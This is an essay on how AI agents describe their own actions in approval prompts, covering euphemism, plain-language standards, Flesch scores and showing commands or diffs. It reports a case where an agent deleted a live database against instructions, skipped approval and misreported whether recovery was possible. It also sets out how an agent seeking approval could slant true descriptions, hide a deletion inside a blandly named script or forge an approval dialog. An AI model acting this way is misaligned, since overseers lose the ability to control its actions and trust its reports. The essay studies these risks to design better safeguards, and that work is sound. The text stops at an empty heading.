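# Requiring plain language and literal operations in AI agents' descriptions of their actions

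## What an AI agent's action description is, and who relies on it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by writing text and by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, changing databases and sending messages. Much of the research on supervising agents concerns coding agents, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) defines as tools that use language models and can call other tools to carry out software development tasks. The same paper cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up that put the figure at 59% in April 2026.

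A user gives an agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks the concrete steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces the need for permissions to this arrangement. The user did not choose the steps and so needs some way to refuse them.

In an approval step, the agent presents a proposed action, such as writing a file or running a command, and waits for a yes or no before acting. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes one such configuration for agents that help scientists run computing workflows. The agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because a write there could alter its own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM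 Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval at run time in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined.

The approver, the person or program that answers yes or no, often judges partly by an action description. This is the agent's prose account of what it is about to do or has done.

### Who writes the description, and who reads it

An agent usually writes its own action descriptions. This is practical because the model that composes a command already has the task and the files it has read in its context, and adding a few words takes little extra computation. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the tool that runs shell commands has one field for the command and an optional one for a five-to-ten-word description of what the command does. The model fills in both. A fuller version of the same specification from Anthropic adds examples,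 such as "Install package dependencies" for `npm install`. The separate description is a design choice, since the shell tool that Anthropic offers to developers who build their own agents has a field for the command but none for a description.

People who approve an agent's commands also want them explained in prose. *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a request on the forum of the code editor Cursor, asks for an explanation next to each command so that users aren't "approving opaque one-liners". The request is reasonable, because plenty of people who use agents can't read a shell command with confidence, and even those who can would rather not parse many of them.

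How much approvers rely on the agent's prose varies by product. According to the inventory by Wang and colleagues, Claude Code by default shows the raw command, or, for file edits, a diff, which lists line by line what a change removes and adds. ChatGPT Actions and Manus ask for permission with hardly any information. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes the human as approving a summary that the agent writes, which is too broad as a general account. It fits best where the approver signs off on a whole plan, as in Devin, because a plan is prose throughout.

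Other products fall somewhere in the middle. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, a help page for the editor Visual Studio Code, tells users to expand the tool details in an approval prompt to review the inputs. An approver who doesn't expand them decides based only on what the prompt already shows. Developers who build on Claude Code can replace its approval prompt with their own. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software passes them the tool's name and input, and they decide what the user sees.

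Some approvers are programs. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a model reviews actions such as shell commands and network requests, partly because people tire of prompts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of prompts. The automated approvers that the paper compares judge the text of the user's request, the proposed command, or the interaction history. That history can include the agent's own prose, so reassuring wording could in principle sway a program as it does a person.

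People also read the description after the agent has acted. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents do. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code, and for such actions the agent's closing report may be the only account most of these developers get. That report is not very dependable, since 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

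### Prose, operation and effect

Take a constructed example, with no real company behind it. An agent that maintains a customer database asks for approval with the description "Tidy up stale customer entries". The command it will run is

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2024-01-01';`

which removes every customer whose last order dates from before 2024. There are 41,200 of them, and no backup of their records exists.

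The case has three layers. The prose is the five-word description. The literal operation is the exact command, file change or tool call that the computer will execute, with all its arguments, which here is the line above. The effect is what the operation changes when it runs, here the permanent loss of 41,200 customer records.

Information is lost between each layer and the next. "Tidy up" could describe deleting records, merging duplicates or moving old accounts to an archive, and only the command specifies which of these the approver is agreeing to. The command contains a verb, a table and a date, but not the number 41,200 or any information about backups. The same command would harm nobody if it were run on a test copy of the database.

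Wu and colleagues illustrate this last gap with `make clean && make`, a standard command for deleting old build files and recompiling a program. They run it in two project folders that differ only in a configuration file. In one folder the command deletes files that the computer can regenerate, while in the other it deletes the source code and the project's entire history. An approver who reads only the command cannot tell which it will do.

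Much of the difficulty in the database example is that the description isn't false. The entries are arguably stale, and deleting them is arguably tidying. A more literal description would also have fit the space available. "Delete 41,200 customer records that have no backup" is eight words, and Anthropic's specification asks for five to ten. But to write that sentence, the agent would have had to count the rows and look for a backup, because the command it had just composed contained neither fact.

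### A documented case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts that he had told the agent not to change code without permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

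The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself and came away thinking the agent had either made up its answer or not known which recovery options existed. Masad said that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The details of the conversation come mainly from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but it seems fairly certain that the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

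Plain language did not make the agent's account accurate. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as writing, once Lemkin pressed it, that it had "destroyed all production data", but this overstated the damage. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, includes a machine-written explanation that still describes the loss as permanent.

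The agent also skipped the approval step. According to SFist (2025), it wrote that it had disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The instruction could not prevent the agent from changing the database. Rules about how an agent must describe its actions help only if separate software blocks the action until the approver has answered.

### Three kinds of writer

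Lemkin guessed that the agent either invented its answer or didn't know better. Both are guesses about what kind of writer the agent was, and what follows depends on distinguishing three kinds.

A careless agent misdescribes its actions without intending to mislead. It repeats the word "stale" because the user used it, and it never checks for a backup. Wu and colleagues design mostly for this kind of problem, in which an agent given a harmless request makes mistakes or does more than the user meant, but they also account for an agent misled by text in a project file.

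An approval-seeking writer has been shaped, by training or feedback, to word things so that they get approved. Suppose an agent's training rewards finished tasks, and reviewers tend to question or refuse requests to "delete" records but approve requests to "tidy up" records. Mild wording then becomes more common, even if nobody intended it. The model only has to learn which wording gets approved, and needn't represent the records as something to hide.

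The writer of a description may be trying to hide the action. Weng assumes the extreme case, in which an adversary controls the agent's reasoning, commands, summaries and everything it displays on screen. An attacker could gain this control by planting instructions in a document the agent reads, tampering with a tool, or supplying a model with a built-in backdoor. In Weng's example, the approver sees "Apply the recommended editor settings" while the underlying command downloads code from the internet and runs it. The example used a scripted stand-in for the agent, so it illustrates the threat but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The security company Checkmarx had earlier demonstrated this type of forged approval dialog under the name Lies-in-the-Loop. Weng writes that the vendors Checkmarx notified classed the problem as outside the threats they defend against.

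Any of the three could have written "Tidy up stale customer entries", and the approver generally can't tell which one did. Distinguishing the three kinds is therefore of little use for diagnosing a particular sentence, but it helps in asking what must be true of a system for a safeguard against it to work.

### Three requirements, and what to ask of them

A designer who distrusts the agent's prose can impose three requirements. The first is to show the approver the literal operation, including the command, the diff and the resources it touches, so that the decision doesn't depend on a paraphrase. The second is a controlled hazard vocabulary, a closed list of terms that each have one meaning and a stated criterion for use. The description must use a term whenever its criterion applies. The third is an automatic check of the prose for euphemisms.

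Showing the operation, using hazard terms and checking for euphemisms work on different layers. An approver who is shown the operation doesn't have to rely on the description, but still has to infer the effect. A hazard term such as "irreversible deletion" is a claim about the effect, which a person or system must establish before the term can be applied correctly. A euphemism check that reads only the description can object to "tidy up", but it cannot discover the 41,200 records.

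Each of these measures plausibly helps with the database example if the writer is merely careless. The word `DELETE` appears on the screen, or the list raises the question of whether a backup exists, or the checker flags the phrase and asks for a plainer one. An approval-seeking writer is harder to constrain, because it can comply and still slant the description. If two hazard terms arguably fit, it will tend to choose the one that worries people less, and if the checker rejects "tidy up", it can easily find another mild phrase.

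A deceptive agent can technically satisfy all three requirements. It can put the deletion inside a script with a dull name and ask to run the script, so that the literal operation displayed is accurate but gives the approver almost no information. It can choose the wrong hazard term. It can also get past a euphemism checker by lying in plain words, for example by describing the deletion as "Count customer records from before 2024", which contains no euphemism.

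The requirements can still be useful. Carelessness may well account for most of the harm agents do at present, and a measure that stops only careless errors would be worth adopting if the burden were small. But whether a requirement works depends on who is writing, so each one needs to be assessed separately for the three kinds of writer, by how well it works when a capable system chooses its own words.

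The answer must account for two kinds of failure. A silent pass is a harmful action that goes through without its harm being shown and without a warning that nobody could inspect it. The deletion in the constructed example becomes a silent pass if the approver sees only the prose and clicks yes. A false block is the refusal of a harmless action, such as the same deletion on a test copy. Any safeguard can eliminate silent passes by refusing everything, so neither figure means much without the other.

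## What counts as a euphemism for a computer operation

Anyone who builds an automatic check for euphemisms must first decide what counts as one. Jing-Schmidt's *Euphemism* presents several definitions. The Oxford English Dictionary defines euphemism as the substitution of a less unpleasant expression for the harsher one "that would more precisely designate what is intended". The linguists Keith Allan and Kate Burridge emphasize motive in their 1991 definition, in which a speaker uses a euphemism instead of a dispreferred expression to avoid losing face or to spare someone else from losing it. William Lutz, who wrote about official and corporate language, defined a euphemism as an inoffensive or positive expression designed to avoid a harsh reality.

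Many euphemisms do no harm. When people say that a colleague's father "passed away", everyone knows that he died. Crespo-Fernández separates this considerate use from the use of mild words to conceal facts, which Lutz called doublespeak and Allan and Burridge called deceptive euphemism. George Orwell wrote about concealment in "Politics and the English Language" (1946). His examples, which EBSCO's *Euphemism* (2015) repeats, include "pacification" for bombarding defenceless villages and "elimination of unreliable elements" for killing prisoners. He thought people needed such phrases to name these things without picturing them.

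The psychologist Albert Bandura was more interested in the people who use euphemisms. He counted "euphemistic labelling" among the mechanisms of moral disengagement, which let people do harm without reproaching themselves. It is hard to know whether a language model has anything like self-reproach, but an approver doesn't need to know, because the danger in an approval step comes from the euphemism's effect on the reader.

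The definitions also differ on intent. Lutz's word "designed" seems to exclude an agent that writes "tidy up" only because the user did, while the dictionary's definition includes it. The broader definition is more useful for supervising agents, because the person approving "Tidy up stale customer entries" can't see why the agent chose those words, and the 41,200 records are gone either way. A description therefore counts as euphemistic here if it refers to the operation or its effect, a more direct expression was available, and the chosen wording makes the act seem milder to its reader than the direct expression would have.

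### Euphemism and its neighbours

An agent can mislead an approver about the customer database in several other ways, and a check for euphemisms wouldn't necessarily catch them.

| Description of the deletion | Defect | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Tidy up stale customer entries" | Euphemism | Arguably |
| "Count customer records from before 2024" | Falsehood | No |
| "Delete old customer records" | Omission of the missing backup | Yes |
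| "Process old customer entries" | Vagueness | Yes |
| "Run a `DELETE` on rows with `last_order` before 2024" | Jargon | Yes |
| "Modify the customers table" | Too general a word | Yes |

A false description is the easiest defect to prove because it conflicts with the command. An omission is harder to spot when the verb is blunt, because a reader might take the bluntness as a sign that the agent is hiding nothing. Understating the scope, as in "Delete a few old records", is also a defect even when the verb is right, though it has little to do with tone.

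"Modify" is hard to classify when it describes a deletion. The word is true, since every deletion modifies a table, and it isn't especially soothing, but it misleads because of what readers infer. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners expect a speaker to be as informative as the conversation requires. An approver who reads "modify" will therefore tend to assume that the rows will still exist afterwards, since the agent would presumably have written "delete" otherwise. If that inference makes the deletion seem milder, "modify" is also a euphemism.

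A euphemism can also be vague, since "tidy up" doesn't specify an act any better than "process" does. But an attentive approver who reads "process" will notice that they have learned very little, while "tidy up" suggests something small and beneficial, so they may feel no need to ask for details.

### When the mild word is the technical name

Linguists call the plain, neutral expression for a thing an orthophemism and a needlessly harsh one a dysphemism. Allan (2012) sorts expressions by assuming a default test of politeness, which is whether a speaker would normally be expected to use the expression with a casual acquaintance of the opposite sex in a formal, middle-class setting. Euphemisms and orthophemisms pass this test, but dysphemisms don't. The test works tolerably well for expressions about death and bodily functions, but it doesn't help classify descriptions of a command such as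 `git clean`.

In computing, a mild word is often the orthophemism, or direct and neutral term, because it is the operation's official name. Git, a program that records a project's history, has a command called `git clean` that deletes files in the project folder that Git isn't tracking. Git has no copy of those files and can't restore them. An agent that writes "Run git clean on the project folder" has used the correct name for a potentially destructive operation, so it could follow an instruction to avoid soft language without changing the sentence.

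"Prune" is similar. Docker runs software in isolated containers, which keep their lasting data in volumes. The command `docker volume prune --all` deletes every volume that no container uses. Those volumes may hold years of unneeded data, or they may hold a database whose container someone removed yesterday and meant to recreate.

The effect of a "purge" depends on what the agent is purging, however harsh the word sounds. Purging a web cache removes copies that the original server can supply again, while purging a message queue can delete orders that exist nowhere else. Garbage collection usually means that a running program reclaims memory it can no longer reach, which happens constantly and is harmless. Git's garbage collection, however, deletes old history that nothing refers to any more, and this occasionally includes the last copy of work that someone discarded by mistake.

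Some computer terms sound harsh but describe operations that are often harmless. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Euphemism* lists "terminate" as a euphemism for "kill", but on Unix-like systems both words are literal. The `kill` command sends a signal to a running program, by default a request to terminate. With the option `-0`, it only checks whether the program exists. Killing a program can do damage, for example if it was halfway through writing a file, but often the user just restarts it. A checker that judged harshness by ordinary English usage would flag "kill the stuck process" and allow "prune unused volumes".

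The same sentence can be direct to one reader and euphemistic to another. If an agent writes "Truncate the customers table before reloading it", a database engineer knows that `TRUNCATE` deletes every row, so the sentence is direct for that reader. A small shop's owner, who knows "truncate" as a word for shortening, would expect it to remove only the end of the table. The word makes the deletion of all the shop's customer records seem milder than "delete" would, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. For the same reason, "Kill the orphaned child processes" is routine to the engineer, but the shop owner might well refuse it, which would be a false block.

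To classify a description, a checker has to make an assumption about who will read it. Technical terms are best for an engineer, but for a customer, the agent has to name the effect in ordinary words, even when the technical term is exact.

### Why the words alone don't settle it

These cases suggest a more general claim, that nobody can recognise a euphemism for an operation without knowing which act it names. The argument goes like this:

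1. A euphemism is milder than a direct expression for the same act, so whether a phrase is a euphemism depends on the act it refers to.
2. The same sentence can refer to a harmless act on one occasion and a destructive act on another.
3. A person or program that has only the sentence receives identical input on both occasions, and so has no basis for giving different verdicts.
4. Therefore a verdict based on the sentence alone is wrong on at least one of those occasions.

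In Wu and colleagues' example, `make clean` destroys the source code in one of two project folders. "Clean the project folder" could describe running the command in either folder, but it is a euphemism only where the source code is destroyed.

Someone could reject the first premise and define euphemism purely as a style of writing. A checker could then recognise it from the text, but its findings would be of little use to an approver, because agents also describe harmless acts in that style.

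The conclusion rules out a reliable verdict but leaves room for a good guess. How good depends heavily on how often the mild phrase refers to a destructive act. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 descriptions containing "clean up", 10 refer to a destructive act. A checker that always flags the phrase catches all 10 but raises 990 false alarms, while one that never flags it raises no false alarms but misses all 10. Computational linguists call phrases like "clean up" potentially euphemistic terms, since they are euphemisms in some contexts and literal in others.

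Tone can give a euphemism away. "Elimination of unreliable elements" sounds sinister to almost anyone, even without a list of the victims. An abstract, roundabout phrase where a short verb would do is a reason to look more closely, and an engineer who read that an agent planned to "right-size the customer table" would probably ask what that meant.

But readers today already know what Orwell's phrase stood for. People seem to be good at judging which of two expressions is softer. *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of 32 people compared 20 pairs of expressions and reached a consensus on the softer one in 18 of them. Unlike those participants, an approver who reads "Tidy up stale customer entries" has no blunt alternative to compare it with. Tone is also often no clue in computing, because engineers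 routinely use "clean" and "prune" for removing unneeded files.

### Whether mild words change judgments

Psychologists have tested whether readers discount mild wording or distrust whoever uses it. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with 1,906 residents of the United States. Participants read statements about what someone had done, worded with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term, so that Emily worked at a "meat processing plant" or at a "slaughterhouse" (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021, *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*).

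In the first two studies, participants rated how much they agreed with the action and how true or deceptive the statement was. In another, participants judged the speaker's trustworthiness and moral character. The last study tested whether the effect depends on ignorance of the facts. Some participants received factual details of the event and others received none.

Participants judged actions more favourably when the statement used the agreeable term. They still rated both versions as largely truthful and clearly different from lies, and considered speakers who used either kind of term much more trustworthy and moral than liars. An agent that describes a deletion mildly may therefore gain some of the advantage of a lie with much less damage to its reputation. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023), a thesis covering eight experiments and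 4,828 participants, reports that giving people more knowledge about the actions reduced the influence of the wording but didn't eliminate it.

Other researchers have found the same shift in judgment:

- Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski found less support for practices used on terrorist suspects when the wording was "torture" than when it was "enhanced interrogation", according to Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019).
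- Stanley and Neck (2024), in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, studied bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants. Euphemistic labels made the acts seem less severe, and as a result people were less inclined to punish them.
- *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’* used six scenarios about corporate conduct, with different people reading the plain and the euphemistic versions. Readers judged unethical practices significantly less unethical in euphemistic terms, and this held even for readers who thought companies hypocritical.

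The result about hypocrisy matters for approvers because it suggests that general suspicion of the source gives little protection against slanted wording. Such wording can still count against the speaker. In Walker's thesis, Democrats and Republicans regarded speakers who used the other party's language as untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded. But those participants could recognise the slant as the other side's, and it's hard to see what would similarly alert an approver to the slant in "tidy up".

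None of this shows how large the effect would be in an approval prompt, but figures from Gorodnicheva and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their 38 participants read 40 short scenarios in three versions and rated the violation of norms in each from 0 to 5. The average was 4.09 with direct words, 3.61 with euphemisms and 0.74 for neutral versions with no wrongdoing. Euphemisms therefore lowered the rating by about half a point, roughly a seventh of the difference between the direct and neutral versions. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the length, frequency and emotional charge of the words. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were no less affected, though 38 people are too few to say much about that.

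Half a point probably overstates the effect of wording alone. The researchers didn't register their plan in advance, and one of their pairs replaces "lie" with "conceal", which are arguably different acts, since a person can conceal an illness by keeping quiet. In a pretest, 50 other people rated the same scenarios on a three-point scale, and the averages were 2.14 and 2.01, a much smaller difference.

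A shift of this size would rarely turn an obvious refusal into an approval, but it would matter for borderline requests, and an agent working all day produces many of those. The effect might also be larger for an approver than for these participants, who read a scenario that made the situation fairly clear. An approver who sees a five-word description and no command has less information, and Walker's results suggest that wording has more influence when details are lacking.

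That is an extrapolation of a couple of steps. The participants in these studies all judged people's conduct, mostly in moral terms, and none were deciding whether to let a program run. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), reviewing research on wording effects, warn that some of the best-known results haven't held up. In one field experiment, turnout was 95.5% among people asked survey questions about being "a voter" and 81.8% among those asked whether it was important "to vote", but later researchers failed to replicate the effect. The finding that euphemisms soften judgments seems more reliable, since separate groups have obtained it with different materials. It is much less certain that the effect extends from ratings to users' decisions to click "Allow".

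When Stanley and Neck restated the euphemisms in plain terms for some participants, the effect on severity and punishment shrank but did not disappear. If approvers behave the same way, printing `DELETE` underneath "tidy up" will correct only part of the first impression, so it would be better to replace the mild phrase than to keep both.

### The euphemism treadmill

Speakers adopt a gentle expression for something unpleasant, and listeners learn what it stands for. Eventually the unpleasantness attaches to the new expression, and speakers look for another. The psychologist Steven Pinker named this the euphemism treadmill. Hardly anyone now hears kindness when an employer says it has "let someone go". Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues (2016) tested a phrase that people still use widely in speech and scholarly writing, and reported the result in *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism*.

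Software companies began to "sunset" products, and customers soon learned that this meant the products would stop working. Command names have more stable meanings, because the documentation specifies what `git clean` does regardless of how people feel about the word "clean". People replace euphemisms once their meaning becomes familiar, but this mostly affects the prose around the command, where an agent can write "tidy up", "streamline" or a newer term.

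Any fixed list of forbidden euphemisms goes out of date. By the time the list is in use, some entries will have lost their softening effect, so flagging them achieves little, and newer phrases that still soften will be missing. A maintainer can keep adding words, but an agent can produce a new euphemism much faster than a person can notice one.

Approvers may not learn on their own what a euphemism stands for, and until they do, "tidy up" will keep sounding like housekeeping. Customers learn what "sunset" means because the product stops working, but an approver who allows "Tidy up stale customer entries" may not discover for months that the records are gone, and may never connect the loss to that sentence.

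## What a plain-language rule can demand, and what it misses

Lists of forbidden phrases go out of date, so a designer might give the agent a more general rule to describe every action in plain language. Standards bodies and governments have already defined the term, mostly for documents that people write for the public.

### What existing standards ask for

*Plain language*, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines plain language as communication so clear in wording, structure and design that its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. The standard gives an error message as one example of a document, so an approval prompt presumably counts too. It counts people who only skim as readers. When readers' needs conflict, those of the primary audience come first, so a sentence about truncating a table has to suit the person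 deciding whether to click "Allow".

The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* lists the four principles behind the definition: a document should be relevant, findable, understandable and usable. Relevance is the hardest for an agent's description to meet. Someone deciding whether to allow a deletion needs to know that no backup exists. "Tidy up stale customer entries" leaves that out, so it fails on relevance even though every word is familiar.

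The U.S. *Plain Writing Act of 2010* sets a looser test, defining plain writing as "clear, concise, well-organized" and in keeping with other best practices for the subject and audience. It covers documents such as tax forms and letters about federal benefits, but not regulations. Agencies must train their staff and report each year on their own compliance, but the Act rules out judicial review, so nobody can sue an agency over an unclear letter. A letter could also arguably be clear, concise and well organised while leaving out a fact its reader needed.

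The Indian Health Service's *The Plain Writing Act* advises its writers to use the active voice, short sentences and few acronyms, and to avoid jargon. Software can check some of this by counting the words in a sentence, flagging most passive verbs and looking up each word in a list of common ones. "Tidy up stale customer entries" would pass all these checks. Software that checks only the sentence can't determine its relevance, which depends on facts about the database. ISO says that plain language is about how successfully readers can use a document, rather than about mechanical measures such as readability formulas.

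### Reading ease and candour

The best known of those formulas is the reading-ease score that Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means easier text, and by convention plain English starts at about 60. The sentence "I will tidy up some old files" has 7 words and 8 syllables, which gives 206.835 − 7.105 − 96.686 = 103.0. A candid alternative, "I will delete forty files that have no backup", has 9 words and 12 syllables, which gives 206.835 − 9.135 − 112.8 = 84.9. The soothing sentence scores 18 points higher.

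It would be wrong to conclude that candour makes a sentence hard to read. The candid sentence scores lower mainly because "delete", "forty" and "backup" have two syllables each, and a writer can replace some of them. Suppose the agent is about to delete forty files of which no other copy exists:

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will tidy up some old files" | 7 | 8 | 103.0 |
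| "I will delete forty files that have no backup" | 9 | 12 | 84.9 |
| "I will wipe forty files and no one can get them back" | 12 | 13 | 103.0 |
| "I will keep all the old files" | 7 | 7 | 115.1 |

The bluntest sentence and the soothing one have the same score, and the highest-scoring sentence is a lie. All four score well above 60, so a rule that set that minimum would accept them all.

Flesch meant his formula for passages of about a hundred words, and scores for single sentences vary widely. The numerals that a candid description needs make this worse. "Delete 41,200 customer records that have no backup" scores 61.2 if the program counts "41,200" as one syllable, but −12.8 if it counts the eight syllables spoken aloud. "Tidy up stale customer entries" scores 49.5, so which description scores as easier depends on how the program counts digits.

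### What a candid sentence has to contain

A more useful rule would specify content. To find out what that content is, one can ask which facts would change a sensible approver's answer. For a deletion there are at least five:

- **A verb that names the operation.** An approver might happily let the agent archive old records but not delete them.
- **The object.** Deleting customer records usually matters more than deleting temporary files.
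- **The quantity.** Someone could retype four lost records from old invoices, but not 41,200.
- **Whether anyone can undo it.** With a recent backup, a mistaken deletion costs an afternoon's work.
- **Whom it affects.** On a test copy, the same command inconveniences a developer or two.

If a description omits any of these, two actions that deserve different answers can get the same description. The list is a minimum, and other kinds of action need other facts. For example, an approver deciding whether to let an agent send data has to know who will receive it.

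Under this rule, the request in the database example becomes: "Delete the records of 41,200 customers who last ordered before 2024. There is no backup, so nobody can restore them, and those customers will lose their accounts."

That is longer than Claude Code's specification allows, but the five-word "Irreversibly delete 41,200 customers' records" arguably covers all five items. The shorter version's reading-ease score is −18.2, even with the number counted as one syllable, so a readability check would reject it. Before writing either version, the agent must look up the count and check for a backup.

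The rule is worth adopting for careless writers because an agent that has to state a quantity must get one from somewhere, and it may well discover that "some stale entries" means most of the table.

### Complete and still misleading

An agent could also describe the same deletion this way: "Speed up customer searches and keep every active account intact by deleting 41,200 inactive customers' records, which the backups do not include."

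The sentence includes all five items, and every statement in it could be true, since a smaller table is often a little faster to search. But it opens with two apparent benefits, and the second isn't one, because the command was never going to affect the active accounts. "Deleting" is the twelfth word, so someone who skims may not reach it, and a narrow prompt window might cut it off. The missing backup comes last, in a clause that sounds like a remark about how the company organises its backups.

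A designer could respond by requiring the loss to come first, but the writer would still choose the unit. If each record takes up about 150 bytes, "Delete 6 MB of inactive customers' records, which the backups do not include" correctly describes the loss of about 40,000 records, yet most people would think the amount trivial. The designer could then require a count of records, but the writer would still decide whether to call the customers "inactive" or "people who haven't ordered since 2023". A writer seeking approval can still slant the sentence in whatever ways the rules don't yet cover.

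Plain style may even make a slanted sentence more persuasive. *Requirements for plain writing*, a US government guidance page, says that straightforward presentation makes an organisation "appear more trustworthy". This is a welcome side effect when the content is honest, but short, active sentences would presumably make a misleading description seem more trustworthy too.

Testing on readers would catch much of what the five-item rule misses. ISO's guidelines include evaluation with readers, and a designer could show the sentence about faster searches to twenty people and ask each what will be gone afterwards. If half of them didn't mention customer records, the sentence would have failed, whatever it contained. But an agent writes a new sentence for each action, and nobody can test each one on readers before every click.

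A designer can test a fixed form, however. If the prompt has separate fields for the operation, the object, the count, reversibility and the people affected, the writer can't choose their order or play down a missing backup by putting it in a subordinate clause. Fixed hazard terms similarly limit the choice of words.

### What developers ask of their own models

The companies that build these models have rules that affect wording, mostly through broader duties. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, has a section headed "Control and communicate side effects". The section has the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. It says the model should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer approaches that are easy to reverse and disrupt other people as little as possible. Suggested precautions before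 an irreversible step include making a backup, doing a trial run and keeping a clear record of the actions taken. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the duty as "minimize and disclose irreversible actions". OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and its announcements of those revisions mention no change to this section.

An example in OpenAI's Model Spec shows why blunt verbs aren't enough. A user asks the assistant to "clean up" their email by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional messages. In the reply marked as a violation, the assistant plainly agrees to "unsubscribe" and "delete", then starts doing so in bulk. The fault is that it hasn't shown the user what it will remove or asked about borderline cases. In the approved reply, the assistant warns that both steps could be hard to undo. It offers to list the newsletters before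 unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional messages instead of deleting them. This reply adds reversibility to the verb and object given in the first, and the list would show how many newsletters are affected.

The Model Spec also describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Here the mild phrase comes from the user, who meant something much smaller. If the assistant had first asked "Shall I clean up your desktop?", the user would have said yes, and neither would have noticed the misunderstanding. Repeating the user's words doesn't show the user how the agent has interpreted them, even though it feels faithful.

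OpenAI also wants some fixed fields, in a partly structured record of the limits of an agent's authority. The record would have entries for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that a platform can validate and enforce those limits. It covers what an agent may do in general, not what a single command does, and it keeps a free-text field for additional details, where a writer would have the same freedom as before.

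Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states its rule as a matter of character, asking for a model that is helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". True statements can be deceptive in the ordinary sense, so the sentence about faster searches would break this rule if an agent worded it to mislead. If an agent wrote the same sentence through carelessness, it would be harder to call that deception, but the approver would be just as badly informed. The five-item rule, unlike a duty not to deceive, applies to the sentence regardless of who wrote it or why.

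Anthropic also says that its more specific guidelines, such as those on tool integrations, should never conflict with the constitution. By the same reasoning, a word limit on descriptions shouldn't excuse an agent for failing to mention a missing backup. The example in Claude Code's specification, "Install package dependencies", is a verb and an object, which is enough for a routine installation. An agent that followed this pattern in the database example would write only "Delete customer records", without mentioning the missing backup.

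All of these are instructions to a model, and training may not make the model follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A designer who adds a wording rule to an agent's project file is also relying on the model to follow it. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control. Lemkin's instruction to Replit's agent to show its changes first was a preference.

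A designer can enforce part of a plain-language rule by having separate software reject any request whose count or reversibility field is empty. But the software would still accept a wrong count, such as 412 instead of 41,200.

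## Showing the command, the diff and the affected resources

An approver could catch a wrong count by looking at the operation itself. A prompt can display the command, a diff, or a list of the resources the operation affects, and each gives the approver different information.

### What each one settles

In the database example, the command specifies the operation, the table and the date, but not how many rows match. It doesn't identify the database either, because a program normally chooses the database when it connects, before it sends any command.

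A diff gives the change to a file's text. Suppose the agent also edits the file that controls how many days the company keeps its invoices:

```
-keep_invoices_days = 3650
+keep_invoices_days = 30
```

An approver who sees these lines doesn't have to rely on a description such as "Adjust invoice settings". The diff shows what the file will contain but not which programs read it, so the approver can't tell from the diff whether a cleanup job will delete almost ten years of invoices tonight.

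A program could list every row removed by the customer deletion, but at fifty lines to a page, that diff would fill 824 pages. A total and twenty random rows would be more useful, as long as software rather than the agent picks the rows, because an agent seeking approval could make the deletion look harmless by choosing twenty customers who last ordered in 2009.

A resource list names everything the operation will read, change or delete, such as files, tables, accounts and message recipients. Companies often set up a database so that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. In that case the list should include the `orders` table, even though the command doesn't mention it. But readers can tell little about harm from a list without a verb, because the same 41,200 rows would appear whether the agent was deleting them or adding a postcode to each.

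| Artefact | In the database example | What the approver still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2024-01-01';` | How many rows match, and in which database |
| Diff | 41,200 removed rows | What else depends on those rows |
| Resource list | Live database, `customers` table, 41,200 rows | Whether the rows will still exist afterwards |

An approver who sees the command, the diff and the affected resources still wouldn't learn that the backup is missing, because a backup isn't part of the operation. Somebody has to write software that queries the backup system and puts the result in the approval prompt.

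### Dry runs and plans

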